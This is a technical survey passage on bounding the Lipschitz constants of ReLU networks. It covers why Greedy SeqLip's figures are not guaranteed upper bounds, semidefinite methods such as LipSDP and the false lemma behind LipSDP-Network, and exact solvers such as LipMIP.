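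The worst case may not matter in practice, because a network may be steepest at an input that looks nothing like a real image and much less sensitive near real data. Avant and Morgansen's results give some support to this. For one MNIST image, they could certify a radius of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ with the global product bound and 5.2 × 10⁻² with a bound for the image's neighbourhood. For a CIFAR-10 image, the local bound increased the radius about elevenfold. Both bounds are upper bounds on sensitivity, so comparing them doesn't show how much the true global and local sensitivities differ.

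The reviewers accepted the paper mainly for its theory. The reviewer who had asked for more models had called AutoLip trivial and, after the discussion, agreed with the criticism of the experiments, but considered SeqLip the main contribution because it went beyond multiplying spectral norms. The reviewer with the most objections also came to support acceptance, finding SeqLip an interesting way to bound a fully connected network. The third reviewer valued the first bounds for some large networks in practical use, although AlexNet had been bounded before.

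### Are the bounds close to the true constant?

Scaman and Virmaux describe AutoLip's figure for AlexNet as "probably well above the true Lipschitz constant", but they had no way to check. They left open whether the bounds for large image classifiers are close to the true constants or far too high.

For small networks, *ExLipBaB* (2026) can answer this without a grid. It computes exact Lipschitz constants for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, and it matched the known constants of four ReLU networks to more than ten decimal places. Exact values for the networks in the 2018 table would remove the remaining doubt about the grid search. Comparing them with the formal constant would also show how much of SeqLip's excess comes from unreachable masks and how much from bounding each pair of layers separately.

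The answer probably depends on how long the network has trained. Jordan and Dimakis compared several estimators with the exact local constant during training on a synthetic dataset, and the absolute errors grew as training went on. They argue that such estimates are too unreliable to show how a training method affects the Lipschitz constant. In their exact measurements, penalising the squared size of the weights increased the constant compared with no penalty, which they found surprising.

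*Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) compared SeqLip with four other methods on several MNIST classifiers, near individual test images. It notes that the correct Lipschitz constants are unclear because the estimates from CLEVER, the sampling method, are quite loose in high dimensions.

AlexNet is far too large for exact methods, so the only check is to sample inputs. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) sampled 500 random photographs from ImageNet. The largest ratio of output change to input change between two photographs was 7.32 × 10⁻³, more than eight orders of magnitude below the SeqLip figure. The two figures may come from different weights and input scales, and photographs are so far apart that the ratio between them is a poor guide to the steepest slope nearby. The paper therefore also estimated local constants around each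 photograph. These varied even between photographs of the same class, and the paper expresses confidence that the largest is nearly tight. But the global constant also covers inputs that look nothing like photographs, where the network could be much steeper.

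## Why the computed SeqLip figure is not a guaranteed upper bound

Exact SeqLip is never smaller than the true Lipschitz constant, but Greedy SeqLip, which produced the 2018 estimates for AlexNet and the digit classifiers, can be. Three sources of error can lower its result: the local search may miss the best mask, most of the singular values are dropped for wide layers, and the routine that computes the norms approaches them from below.

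### Why the best mask is hard to find

Scaman and Virmaux's hardness proof uses a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases. The columns of M_1 are n linearly independent vectors h_1, …, h_n with n entries each, and M_2 is a row of ones. Under the mask σ, the squared length of the Jacobian is

(h_1ᵀσ)² + … + (h_nᵀσ)²

Maximising this sum over the cube [0,1]ⁿ was already known to be NP-hard. The printed proof omits a square root when it equates the sum with the spectral norm, but the omission doesn't affect the argument.

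The proof also requires every mask to be reachable, because otherwise it would apply to the formal constant rather than to L. The h_i are linearly independent, so M_1 is invertible and every mask of zeros and ones is reachable. The sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum at one of these masks. L² therefore equals that maximum, and a fast method for deciding whether L ≤ ℓ would also decide whether the maximum is at most ℓ².

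The same construction works for a more familiar problem, maximum cut, which is the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The network has one hidden unit per vertex and one input per edge. Each input connects to the units at the two ends of its edge, with weights 1 and −1, and every output weight is 1. A mask divides the vertices into those switched on and those switched off. The slope with respect to an input is ±1 if its edge runs between the groups and 0 otherwise, so the squared length of the Jacobian is the number of edges between the groups.

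The values entering this network's hidden units always add up to zero, so no input switches all the units on or all of them off. Those two masks would give a slope of zero anyway. If the graph is connected, every other mask is reachable, and L is the square root of the maximum cut.

For a square, which has four vertices and four edges, the network is

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₄) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂) + ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

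The mask (1, 0, 1, 0) switches on opposite corners of the square, which puts all four edges between the groups, so L = 2.

### How a local search gets stuck

The mask (1, 1, 0, 0) for the square network puts only two edges between the groups and gives a norm of √2 ≈ 1.41. Switching any single unit still leaves two edges, so a search that changes one unit at a time, and only when the norm rises, stops at 1.41, which is 29 percent below L. It would have to change the second and third units together to reach the best mask.

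Gradient ascent stops at the same mask. Raising the slopes of the two units that are on, or lowering the slopes of the two that are off, would increase the norm, but the slopes are already at their limits of 1 and 0. For example, gradient ascent with small steps from slopes of (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) ends at (1, 1, 0, 0).

Convexity causes this problem, although it also guarantees that the maximum is at a corner. A convex function can fall and then rise along a line segment, so both ends can be local maxima. A high-dimensional cube can have a great many corners that are local maxima.

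Scaman and Virmaux describe Greedy SeqLip only briefly, as gradient ascent on the mask with gradients from power iteration. They don't give the starting mask, the step size, the stopping rule or the number of restarts. The gradient itself follows from a standard formula for the derivative of a singular value. Write one factor of SeqLip as A = P diag(σ) Q, and let a and b be the leading left and right singular vectors of A. If the largest singular value is unique, then

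∂‖A‖/∂σ_i = (Pᵀa)_i (Qb)_i.

Each step of the ascent computes a and b for the current mask, then raises each slope where the product of the matching entries of a and b is positive and lowers it where the product is negative, keeping all slopes between 0 and 1. The norm at the final mask cannot exceed the maximum over all masks, so Greedy SeqLip is at most exact SeqLip.

The SeqLip figure depends on the type of search. The three-unit network from the explanation of SeqLip, with output weights 0.6, −0.25 and −0.25, has a true constant of 0.6, but a search that flips the single best unit at each step returns only 0.5. It starts with every unit on, where the norm is 0.1, and switches off the first unit, which raises the norm to 0.5. It then stops because flipping any single unit would lower the norm.

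Gradient ascent from the same start reaches 0.6. The norm there is 0.6σ₁ − 0.25σ₂ − 0.25σ₃, so the ascent lowers σ₂ and σ₃ to 0 and leaves σ₁ at 1. But if the ascent starts where 0.25(σ₂ + σ₃) is larger than 0.6σ₁, it lowers σ₁ to 0, raises σ₂ and σ₃ to 1, and ends at 0.5. This region makes up 5/12 of the cube, so a uniformly random start misses the maximum of 0.6 about 42 percent of the time.

Starting with every unit on always works for a network with one input, one output and one hidden layer, unless the positive and negative contributions cancel exactly. With two inputs it can fail. Consider

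f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂).

With both units on, the gradient is (2, 0), which has length 2. With only one on, it is (1, 2) or (1, −2), and the length is √5 ≈ 2.24. Both masks with one unit on are reachable, so L is 2.24. Gradient ascent from the all-on mask stays there and returns 2, because lowering either slope slightly reduces the norm. The single-flip search, which failed on the three-unit network, finds 2.24 here.

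Restarting from several random masks and keeping the largest result makes the search less likely to miss the best mask. On the three-unit network, ten random starts all miss it about once in 6,000 tries. For a wide layer, however, nobody knows what share of starting points leads to the best mask, so no number of restarts guarantees finding it.

### Tests of the local search

Scaman and Virmaux compared the greedy search with an exhaustive one wherever they could run both. They report an error of at most 1 percent overall and at most 0.01 percent for the networks with two inputs. For the networks with 4, 5 and 7 layers, the two results agree to every printed digit. For the ten-layer network, Greedy SeqLip is 2,463.36, about 0.003 percent below the exact SeqLip of 2,463.44. The search may have ended on a slightly worse mask, or the numerical calculation may have stopped a little early.

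The test ran 22 searches over 20 units each, one for each activation layer in the four networks, and every search came very close to the maximum. This is good evidence for small layers but much weaker evidence for the convolutional networks. A layer of 20 units has about a million masks, while the widest layer of the smallest digit classifier has 4,608 units and about 10¹³⁸⁷ masks.

The small searches may also have been unusually easy. If one singular value dominates in each of two neighbouring layers, the norm of their factor is nearly proportional to |⟨σ · v, u⟩|, where u and v are the leading singular vectors. This has only two local maxima, one that keeps all the positive products and one that keeps all the negative ones. Traps like the one in the square network occur only when several directions have similar importance. Scaman and Virmaux don't report the singular values of their trained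 networks, so it's unclear how difficult their test was.

Piat and colleagues also tested SeqLip on their ReLU networks with a known Lipschitz constant of 1. They gave every layer a spectral norm of 1 and aligned each layer's leading output direction with the next layer's leading input direction. They made the entries of these directions non-negative so that ReLU leaves a vector along them unchanged. An input along the first layer's leading input direction therefore keeps its length through the network.

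AutoLip and the true constant both equal 1 on such a network, and exact SeqLip lies between them, so it also equals 1. Any error in the mask search therefore gives a value below the true constant. The search should be easy because the all-on mask is optimal in every factor, and Piat and colleagues expected greedy methods to do exceptionally well.

Piat and colleagues found that a greedy optimiser did clearly worse than a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of masks and repeatedly mutates and recombines the best ones. The genetic version's accuracy was close to 1 on small networks but varied with the number of parameters on larger ones. They conclude that SeqLip rarely gives the correct value when the optimiser doesn't suit the problem, and they call both versions "false" upper bounds.

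This result can be consistent with the 0.01 percent error from 2018, because the two groups probably used different optimisers and starting masks. On these networks, a search that began with every unit on would have had the right answer from the start. Piat and colleagues ran each setting once and published the results only as colour maps, so the size of the errors is hard to judge. Still, their test shows that the accuracy of one greedy implementation doesn't carry over to another.

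### Dropping the smaller singular values

For wide layers, Scaman and Virmaux keep only the 200 largest singular values. This replaces each factor of SeqLip with its upper left block. The norm of a block is at most the norm of the whole matrix, so for every mask the truncated factor's norm is correct or too small.

Truncation can reduce the SeqLip figure to 0 even when the Lipschitz constant L is positive. Let M_1 be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, and let M_2 be the one with entries 0.9 and 1. The network multiplies each positive coordinate by 0.9, so L = 0.9. Suppose we keep only the largest singular value of each layer. The leading output direction of M_1 is the first coordinate and the leading input direction of M_2 is the second, so their inner product is 0 under every mask and truncated SeqLip is 0.

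The comparison with exhaustive search can't reveal this error, because its 20-unit layers have at most 20 singular values each, so a limit of 200 drops none. The second weight matrix in the smallest digit classifier has up to 1,600 nonzero singular values.

A correction can restore the guarantee, provided the search finds the true maximum over masks of the truncated factor. Let A be a full factor. Let t_1 ≥ t_2 ≥ … and s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … be the diagonal entries of Σ̃_{k+1} and Σ̃_k, and suppose the calculation keeps the first E of each. Call the maximum norm of the truncated factor m. The dropped columns of A form a block whose norm is at most t_1 s_{E+1}, because the mask and the matrices of singular vectors never lengthen a vector. In the remaining columns, the dropped rows form a block whose norm is at most t_{E+1} s_1. The squared norm of a matrix is at most the sum of the squared norms of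 its blocks, so

‖A‖² ≤ m² + t_1² s_{E+1}² + t_{E+1}² s_1².

For the diagonal example, the right-hand side is 0 + 0.81 + 0.81, and its square root gives a bound of 1.27. This is valid but looser than AutoLip's bound of 1. AutoLip's value t_1 s_1 can always be used for a factor when it is smaller.

The correction is small only if the first dropped singular value is small compared with the largest. Dividing the inequality by t_1² s_1² gives

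(corrected factor ÷ AutoLip factor)² = (m/(t_1 s_1))² + ρ_k + ρ_{k+1},

where ρ is the first dropped singular value divided by the largest, squared for the first and last layers of the network. On AlexNet, Greedy SeqLip lowered the bound by an average factor of 1.31 per activation layer, so m/(t_1 s_1) was about 0.76. If every ρ were 0.05, the guaranteed gain per layer would fall to 1.21, and the estimate for the whole network would rise by a factor of about 1.7. If the two ratios at a layer added up to 0.42 or more, the gain there would disappear.

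Convolutions on large images probably have ratios well above this, because neighbouring spatial frequencies have nearly equal norms. For example, a convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel of equal weights, one input channel and one output channel has 3,025 singular values on a 55 × 55 image that wraps around at the edges, and the 201st is about three-quarters of the largest. For two such layers in a row, the corrected bound would be no better than AutoLip's. The actual truncation error could be much smaller, because the correction assumes the dropped directions combine in the worst possible way.

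### Norms that power iteration approaches from below

Power iteration estimates the norm of a matrix M as ‖Mv‖ for some unit vector v, so even in exact arithmetic the estimate never exceeds ‖M‖ and is usually a little below it. This underestimate affects AutoLip as well as SeqLip. Scaman and Virmaux's algorithm runs for a user-chosen number of rounds and does not check how close the result is to ‖M‖.

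The estimate can appear to have settled while its error is still large. Consider a matrix with 10,000 singular values, one equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0.9. A random unit vector typically has a squared component of about 1/10,000 along the leading direction. Starting from such a vector, the estimate is 0.9005 after nine rounds and 0.9007 after ten. If the iteration stops when the change drops below 0.1 percent, the resulting estimate is 10 percent too low. For ten such layers, the computed product would be 0.35 instead of 1. About thirty rounds reduce the error for a single layer to 0.3 percent.

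*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* gives the error after T rounds as proportional to (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. The constant of proportionality depends on the unknown angle between the starting vector and the leading singular vector, so the rate alone does not give a bound on the error.

Gram iteration approaches the norm from above instead. Set G_0 = M and G_{t+1} = G_tᵀ G_t. Each round squares every singular value, so ‖G_t‖ = ‖M‖^(2^t). The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F, which is easy to compute from a matrix's entries, is at least as large as the spectral norm. Therefore

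‖M‖ ≤ ‖G_t‖_F^(1/2^t)

after any number of rounds. If M has n nonzero singular values, the bound is too high by a factor of at most n^(1/2^(t+1)), whatever the gaps between them. For n = 10,000 and ten rounds, that is less than half a percent. On the matrix with one singular value of 1 and the rest at 0.9, six rounds give 1.0001.

Together, the two methods bound the norm from above and below. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), whose norm is 6.7082, they give the following values when power iteration starts from (1, 0).

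| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0000 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | 6.6717 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | 6.7077 | 6.7083 |

Delattre and colleagues applied Gram iteration to convolutional layers in 2023. Squaring the full matrix of a convolution would take far too much computation, but the method can bound the small matrix for each frequency separately. The largest of these bounds holds for the whole layer if the image wraps around at the edges.

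Most networks pad images with zeros instead of wrapping them around. A zero-padded convolution gives the same result as placing the image in a larger frame of zeros, applying the wrap-around convolution and cropping the output. Adding zeros and cropping can't lengthen a vector, so the norm of the wrap-around convolution on the larger frame is an upper bound on the norm of the zero-padded one. A stride discards some of the outputs, so the bound also holds for strided layers, though it may be loose.

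Replacing power iteration with Gram iteration makes the computed AutoLip figure an upper bound, apart from rounding errors, which a certified bound must also cover. It doesn't do the same for Greedy SeqLip, because an upper bound on the norm at the masks the search tried may not hold at the masks it didn't try.

### When the error makes the estimate invalid

Greedy SeqLip falls below L only if the greedy search underestimates exact SeqLip by more than exact SeqLip exceeds L. In deep networks that excess is often large. For the ten-layer network with two inputs, exact SeqLip is 144 times the largest slope that Scaman and Virmaux found on their grid. The search could underestimate each of the nine factors by 42 percent before their product fell below that slope. For the four-layer network, it could underestimate each of the three factors by 33 percent. The true constants may be somewhat higher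 than the grid values, but search errors of 0.01 percent are far too small to close the gap. The greedy figures for these networks are therefore almost certainly above L, although the method doesn't guarantee it.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, exact SeqLip equals L if the hidden units have linearly independent weight vectors. Greedy SeqLip then equals L if the search finds a best mask and is too small otherwise. For the network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), gradient ascent from the all-on mask gives 2 instead of 2.24. Using 2 in a robustness certificate would make the certified radius 12 percent too large. In networks with many more hidden units than inputs, exact SeqLip usually exceeds L by more, because no input produces most of their masks, so the greedy result can fall further short of exact SeqLip before it drops below L.

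Depth alone doesn't protect against the error either. The test networks of Piat and colleagues have no excess at any depth, because their layers are perfectly aligned. Training that brings the product of norms close to the true constant also reduces the excess. A greedy estimate is therefore riskiest for the networks with the tightest bounds, where a robustness certificate is also most useful.

For AlexNet and the deeper digit classifiers, nobody knows how large the excess is. It probably raises the estimates by more than the search error lowers them, as it did for the small networks, but truncation adds another error of unknown size.

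### Conflicting descriptions in the literature

Fazlyab and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the greedy algorithm's bound "may underapproximate the Lipschitz constant", while *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* lists SeqLip among the methods that give certified global bounds. The two statements describe different quantities. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* uses the exact maximum over masks in its formula, which makes the bound valid, and doesn't mention the greedy search. Fazlyab and colleagues are describing the number that the 2018 software produces for wide layers, and the examples above confirm that it can be too low.

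*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* isn't fully consistent on this point. Its earlier comparison of estimation methods describes SeqLip as approximate and contrasts it with methods that offer much stronger guarantees. The paper also calls the result of power iteration an upper-bound estimate of the spectral norm, although power iteration approaches that norm from below.

The confusion began in the original paper, where Scaman and Virmaux list Greedy SeqLip under "Upper bounds" in their tables but call the AlexNet figure an "upper bound approximation" in the text. None of the paper's three reviewers asked whether the greedy figure was still an upper bound. Two said they hadn't checked the proofs in detail, and the third couldn't see why the mask search was a combinatorial problem.

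Neither Greedy SeqLip nor any figure that relies on power iteration is a strict upper bound, but AutoLip itself is one whenever the layer norms in the product are exact or too high. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) is therefore too broad when it cites the 2018 paper for approximations based on automatic differentiation that "do not provide strict upper bounds".

For a wide network, a guaranteed bound can still partly account for misaligned layers. Theorem 3 of Scaman and Virmaux bounds exact SeqLip without a search over masks. Computing this bound requires accurate leading singular vectors and upper bounds on the layer norms and singular-value ratios. The bound improves on AutoLip only when those ratios are small. Otherwise, a guaranteed improvement requires an upper bound on the maximum over masks, which semidefinite programming can provide.

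## Certified and exact treatments of the mask problem, 2019 to 2026

Since 2018, researchers have replaced SeqLip's greedy search with two kinds of method. Semidefinite programs bound the norm for all masks at once, so they give a guaranteed upper bound even for layers too wide for exhaustive search. Exact solvers search only the masks that some input produces, so they can find the exact Lipschitz constant, but only for small networks.

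### One inequality for every mask

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, turns each activation slope into a quadratic inequality. Let two inputs differ by d. In a network with one hidden layer, the values entering the hidden units then differ by y = M_1 d. The values leaving them differ by z, where z_i = s_i y_i for some slope s_i between 0 and 1. Therefore

z_i (y_i − z_i) = s_i (1 − s_i) y_i² ≥ 0.

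This inequality holds whatever the slope is, so it holds for every mask. Now choose a weight λ_i ≥ 0 for each hidden unit and suppose that some number ρ satisfies

ρ‖d‖² − ‖M_2 z‖² − 2 Σ λ_i z_i (y_i − z_i) ≥ 0 for all vectors d and z, with y = M_1 d.

For differences that come from the network, the weighted sum is not negative, so ‖M_2 z‖² ≤ ρ‖d‖² and √ρ is an upper bound on L.

The left-hand side is a quadratic form in d and z. It is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The diagonal blocks of that matrix are ρI and 2Λ − M_2ᵀM_2, and the off-diagonal blocks are −M_1ᵀΛ and its transpose, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. The entries depend linearly on ρ and the weights, so finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, which standard software can solve without getting stuck at a local optimum.

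The three-unit network 0.6 ReLU(x + 1) − 0.25 ReLU(x) − 0.25 ReLU(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 0.6. Here d is a single number and every y_i equals d. With the weights 0.36, 0.15 and 0.15 and with ρ = 0.36, the left-hand side becomes

(0.6d − 0.6z_1 − 0.25z_2 − 0.25z_3)² + 0.125(z_2 − z_3)² + 0.05(z_2² + z_3²).

A sum of squares can't be negative, so these three weights prove that L ≤ √0.36 = 0.6, and this bound is exact. For the two-unit network ReLU(3x₁) − ReLU(4x₁ + 5x₂), the weights 41/12 and 1 prove the exact bound √41.

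LipSDP is not always exact. Consider the maximum-cut network of a triangle,

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₃) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂).

At most two of a triangle's three edges can run between two groups, so L = √2 ≈ 1.41. The smallest bound LipSDP can prove is 1.5, with all three weights equal to 1.5. AutoLip gives 3. With one hidden layer, exact SeqLip equals the formal constant (the largest norm over all masks), so it is never looser than LipSDP, and here it is strictly tighter. LipSDP's advantage is that it can still be computed when a layer has hundreds of units.

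A semidefinite solver works with finite precision, so its answer can slightly violate the eigenvalue condition. Certifying the bound requires checking the returned weights and possibly increasing ρ slightly. Xu and Sivaranjani's solver includes such a check and falls back on a closed-form choice of weights when the check fails.

### Many layers without a cut

SeqLip cuts a deep network into brackets with one mask each and multiplies their worst cases. LipSDP doesn't need the cut. Let z_0 = d be the difference between the inputs, z_k the difference after the k-th activation layer, and y_k = M_k z_{k−1} the difference before it. The condition is now

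ρ‖z_0‖² − ‖M_K z_{K−1}‖² − 2 Σ_k Σ_i λ_{k,i} z_{k,i} (y_{k,i} − z_{k,i}) ≥ 0 for all z_0, …, z_{K−1}.

Each z_k is both the output of one activation layer and the input to the next weight matrix, so the program accounts for which directions pass from layer to layer.

The effect is clearest for the network with M_1 = (1, 0)ᵀ, M_2 the 2 × 2 identity and M_3 = (0, 1), where L = 0 but SeqLip gives 1. LipSDP can assign a weight of 1/2 to the second unit of the first hidden layer, 1 to the second unit of the next layer and 0 to the other two units. With these weights and ρ = 0, the left-hand side is (z_{2,2} − z_{1,2})², which is never negative, so LipSDP proves the correct bound of 0.

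LipSDP is also never looser than AutoLip, even with a single weight λ_k for each layer. Since 2z(y − z) = y² − z² − (y − z)², the weighted sum for layer k is at most λ_k(‖M_k z_{k−1}‖² − ‖z_k‖²). If λ_{K−1} = ‖M_K‖², λ_{k−1} = λ_k‖M_k‖² for each earlier layer, and ρ = λ_1‖M_1‖², then each negative term is at least as large in magnitude as the positive term in the same z_k, and the bound √ρ is the product of the layer norms.

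Fazlyab and colleagues call the version with one weight per unit LipSDP-Neuron and the faster version with one weight per layer LipSDP-Layer. On a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 units and 12 minutes for 3,000. It also took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units each, but only after they split the network into five-layer pieces and multiplied the pieces' bounds. Splitting loosens the bound in the same way SeqLip does at every inner layer, but only where the pieces meet.

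### The false lemma behind LipSDP-Network

A third version, LipSDP-Network, adds a weight for every pair of hidden units. Pauli and colleagues reported in 2021 that the lemma behind this version is false, and a small example confirms it. For ReLU, the lemma claims that any two units i and j satisfy

(z_i − z_j)((y_i − y_j) − (z_i − z_j)) ≥ 0.

If the input of unit i rises from 0 to 1 and that of unit j rises from −2 to −1, then y_i = y_j = 1, while z_i = 1 and z_j = 0, so the left-hand side is 1 · (0 − 1) = −1. Each difference lies on its own shifted copy of the activation's graph, and the shift depends on that unit's starting input. The proof wrongly treats the two differences as points on the same curve.

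This error can make the bound worthless. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 between 0 and 1, so L = 1. Both hidden units have the same input weight, so y_1 = y_2, and the false inequality then forces z_1 = z_2. With a weight of 1/2 on the pair, LipSDP-Network accepts every positive ρ as a valid bound.

LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't use the pairwise inequalities, so their guarantees remain valid. But the version with all the pairwise weights can return numbers that are too small. Fazlyab and colleagues report that this version nearly matches a simple lower bound, but the match is no longer evidence of accuracy.

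### GeoLip and the size of the relaxation gap

Wang, Prakriya and Jha's tool, GeoLip, also bounds the formal constant with a semidefinite program. They derive a limit on how far the result of such a program can exceed the formal constant when the network has one hidden layer and a single output.

For the Euclidean norm, let b_i be the weight vector of hidden unit i multiplied by its output weight. The gradient under the mask σ is then Σ σ_i b_i. Writing each slope as σ_i = (1 + ε_i)/2, where ε_i is 1 or −1, gives

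(formal constant)² = max over signs of ¼ ‖Σ (ε_0 + ε_i) b_i‖².

Replacing the number 1 with the extra sign ε_0 doesn't change the maximum, because flipping all the signs leaves the norm unchanged. The relaxation then replaces each sign with a unit vector v_i and each product of two signs with an inner product. This makes the problem convex but allows more solutions, so the new maximum is at least as large as the original.

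Relaxing the signs to unit vectors raises the maximum by a factor of at most π/2, by a theorem of Yurii Nesterov. One can recover signs from the vectors by drawing a random Gaussian vector and letting ε_i be the sign of its inner product with v_i. The average of ε_i ε_j is (2/π) arcsin⟨v_i, v_j⟩. The matrix of these arcsines minus the matrix of the inner products has no negative eigenvalues, and neither does the matrix of the quadratic form being maximised, so the random signs achieve, on average, at least 2/π of the relaxed value. Taking the square root shows that the bound exceeds the formal constant by a factor of at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253.

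For these networks, the relaxation is the dual of LipSDP-Neuron, so both programs have the same optimal value. LipSDP-Neuron's bound is therefore at most 25.3 percent above the formal constant. On the triangle network, it is 6 percent above.

GeoLip is mainly intended for a different norm, in which a perturbation may change every input coordinate by up to a fixed amount. The relevant sensitivity is then the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Maximising this sum means choosing a sign for each input as well as a slope for each hidden unit. Grothendieck's inequality, used in place of Nesterov's theorem, bounds the gap by a factor of Grothendieck's constant, whose exact value is unknown but less than 1.783.

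Neither factor limits the distance to L itself, because the formal constant includes masks that no input can produce. Jordan and Dimakis prove that approximating L is much harder in general. Their result covers single-output ReLU networks on a restricted set of inputs, with perturbations measured by their largest absolute entry or by the sum of their entries' absolute values. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor of d^{1−c} for any constant c > 0, where d is the size of the network's description.

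### Restoring SeqLip's guarantee

Each factor of SeqLip has the form ‖P diag(σ) Q‖, with P = Σ̃_{k+1}V_{k+1}ᵀ and Q = U_k Σ̃_k. This is the masked product of a network with one hidden layer, so LipSDP-Neuron can bound its maximum over masks. The product of these bounds is a guaranteed upper bound on exact SeqLip, and therefore on L. It is never looser than AutoLip's bound, because each factor's bound is at most ‖P‖‖Q‖.

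The program for each factor has one weight per unit of a single layer, and the programs can run in parallel. The widest layer of the smallest digit classifier from 2018 has 4,608 units, and one program for it would probably take well over the 12 minutes that Fazlyab and colleagues needed for 3,000 units. The program would also have to use all the singular values or correct for the ones it drops.

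If the whole network fits into one program, though, splitting it cannot tighten the bound. Let √ρ_k be the bound for bracket k. If each bracket's inequality is multiplied by the ρ's of all later brackets and the results are added, the output term of each bracket cancels the input term of the next. The sum is a valid LipSDP certificate for the whole network, with the same product of ρ's. The full program can use these weights or better ones, so SeqLip with certified factors is only worth using when the full program is too large to solve.

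### HiQ-Lip: a search on quantum-style hardware

He and Xiao (2025), in *HiQ-Lip*, return to searching over masks, using the same norm as GeoLip. For one hidden layer and one output, they assign a sign x_i to each input and a sign y_j to each hidden unit, and look for the signs that minimise the energy

H = −Σ a_{ij} x_i y_j,

where a_{ij} is the weight from input i to hidden unit j times that unit's output weight. Coherent Ising machines, which are optical devices that settle into low-energy sign patterns, are designed for problems of this form.

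Current quantum devices can handle about 100 variables, but a network for MNIST images needs 784 for its inputs alone. HiQ-Lip therefore merges strongly connected variables in pairs until the problem fits. After solving the small problem, it separates the merged variables in stages and re-optimises those whose flips are expected to give the largest gain. He and Xiao tested the method in simulation on hidden layers of 8 to 256 units. At 256 units it ran twice as fast as LiPopt, the polynomial optimisation method of 2020. For networks of three to five layers, they applied it to consecutive pairs of layers, much as SeqLip does, and report that it ran up to 100 times faster than other methods.

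They call the method heuristic but also claim a strict upper-bound guarantee for networks with one hidden layer. The search can't provide this guarantee, because any sign pattern it finds gives only a lower bound on the maximum of −H. The true maximum of −H would be a valid upper bound, because letting each y_j be −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1 can only enlarge the maximum. It would also be at most twice the formal constant.

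For example, the network ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) has Lipschitz constant 3 in this norm. The best signs give 4, but the best result with y_1 = y_2 = 1 is 2, so a search that ended there would return a value below the true constant, which is not a valid upper bound. HiQ-Lip's output is therefore an estimate, like Greedy SeqLip's. If it is lower than LiPopt's bound, the search may have come closer to the formal constant or may have missed the maximum.

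### Exact methods and reachable masks

To find L itself, a method must exclude the masks that no input produces. LipMIP, the method of Jordan and Dimakis, does this with mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints while requiring some variables to be whole numbers. Suppose a hidden unit's input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0 for all inputs in the region of interest, and let the variable a be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints

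v ≤ u·a and v ≥ l·(1 − a)

force v to be at least 0 when a = 1 and at most 0 when a = 0. The values v themselves depend on the network's input through its weights and biases, so the solver can only choose masks that match some input.

LipMIP encodes the gradient calculation in the same program. Passing a value w backwards through a ReLU multiplies it by a. If w lies between l′ and u′, the product p = a·w satisfies

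l′a ≤ p ≤ u′a and w − u′(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ w − l′(1 − a),

and no other number does. The solver then maximises the norm of the gradient.

The network 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) has a formal constant of 3 because of an unreachable mask. The constraints rule out that mask, so the solver finds the true constant, 2.

The method has limits besides its running time. It needs finite values for l and u, so it computes local constants on a bounded region. The linear constraints suit perturbations measured by their largest entry or by the sum of their entries' absolute values, but not by their Euclidean norm. When a unit's input is exactly 0, the constraints allow both values of a. For 0.6 ReLU(x) − 0.25 ReLU(x) − 0.25 ReLU(x), they therefore allow all eight masks at x = 0, and the program returns 0.6 instead of the correct value of 0.1. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such cases by requiring the network to be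 in general position, a condition that almost every network meets.

The 2024 mixed-integer formulation by Sbihi and colleagues covers the Euclidean norm but needs quadratic constraints. LipBaB, which Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan published in 2021, uses branch and bound instead. It computes an upper bound on the Jacobian's norm over a region of inputs, splits the region by the state of a unit that can be on or off within it, and repeats this on the region with the largest bound. ExLipBaB extends the approach from ReLU to other piecewise linear activations.

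LipMIP and LipBaB give a valid upper bound even if the user stops them early, but the running time of an exact method grows exponentially with the number of units in the worst case. LipMIP took an average of 69 seconds, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds, on networks with three hidden layers of 20 units that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. Those runs covered only small regions, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.1. Jordan and Dimakis think LipMIP is unlikely to scale to the largest image classifiers and recommend it for measuring the errors of faster methods.

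### SeqLip against exact local constants

Their main comparison includes Greedy SeqLip. The table gives each method's average estimate as a multiple of the exact local constant, for perturbations measured by their largest entry. The synthetic networks have 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 to 30 units.

| Method | Ones and sevens | Time | Synthetic data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 3.13 | under 1 ms | 10.97 | under 1 ms |
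| Greedy SeqLip | 2.20 | 0.02 s | 1.99 | 0.02 s |
| LipSDP-Network | 2.14 | 21 s | 1.39 | 2.7 s |
| LipMIP's linear relaxation | 1.39 | 0.2 s | 4.62 | 0.03 s |
| LipMIP | 1 | 69 s | 1 | 39 s |
| Random sampling of gradients | 0.58 | 0.3 s | 0.67 | 0.3 s |

On the digits, Greedy SeqLip's estimate was close to LipSDP's and took about a thousandth of the time. Jordan and Dimakis correctly label SeqLip a heuristic. They list LipSDP as an upper bound, but they ran LipSDP-Network, the version without a valid proof.

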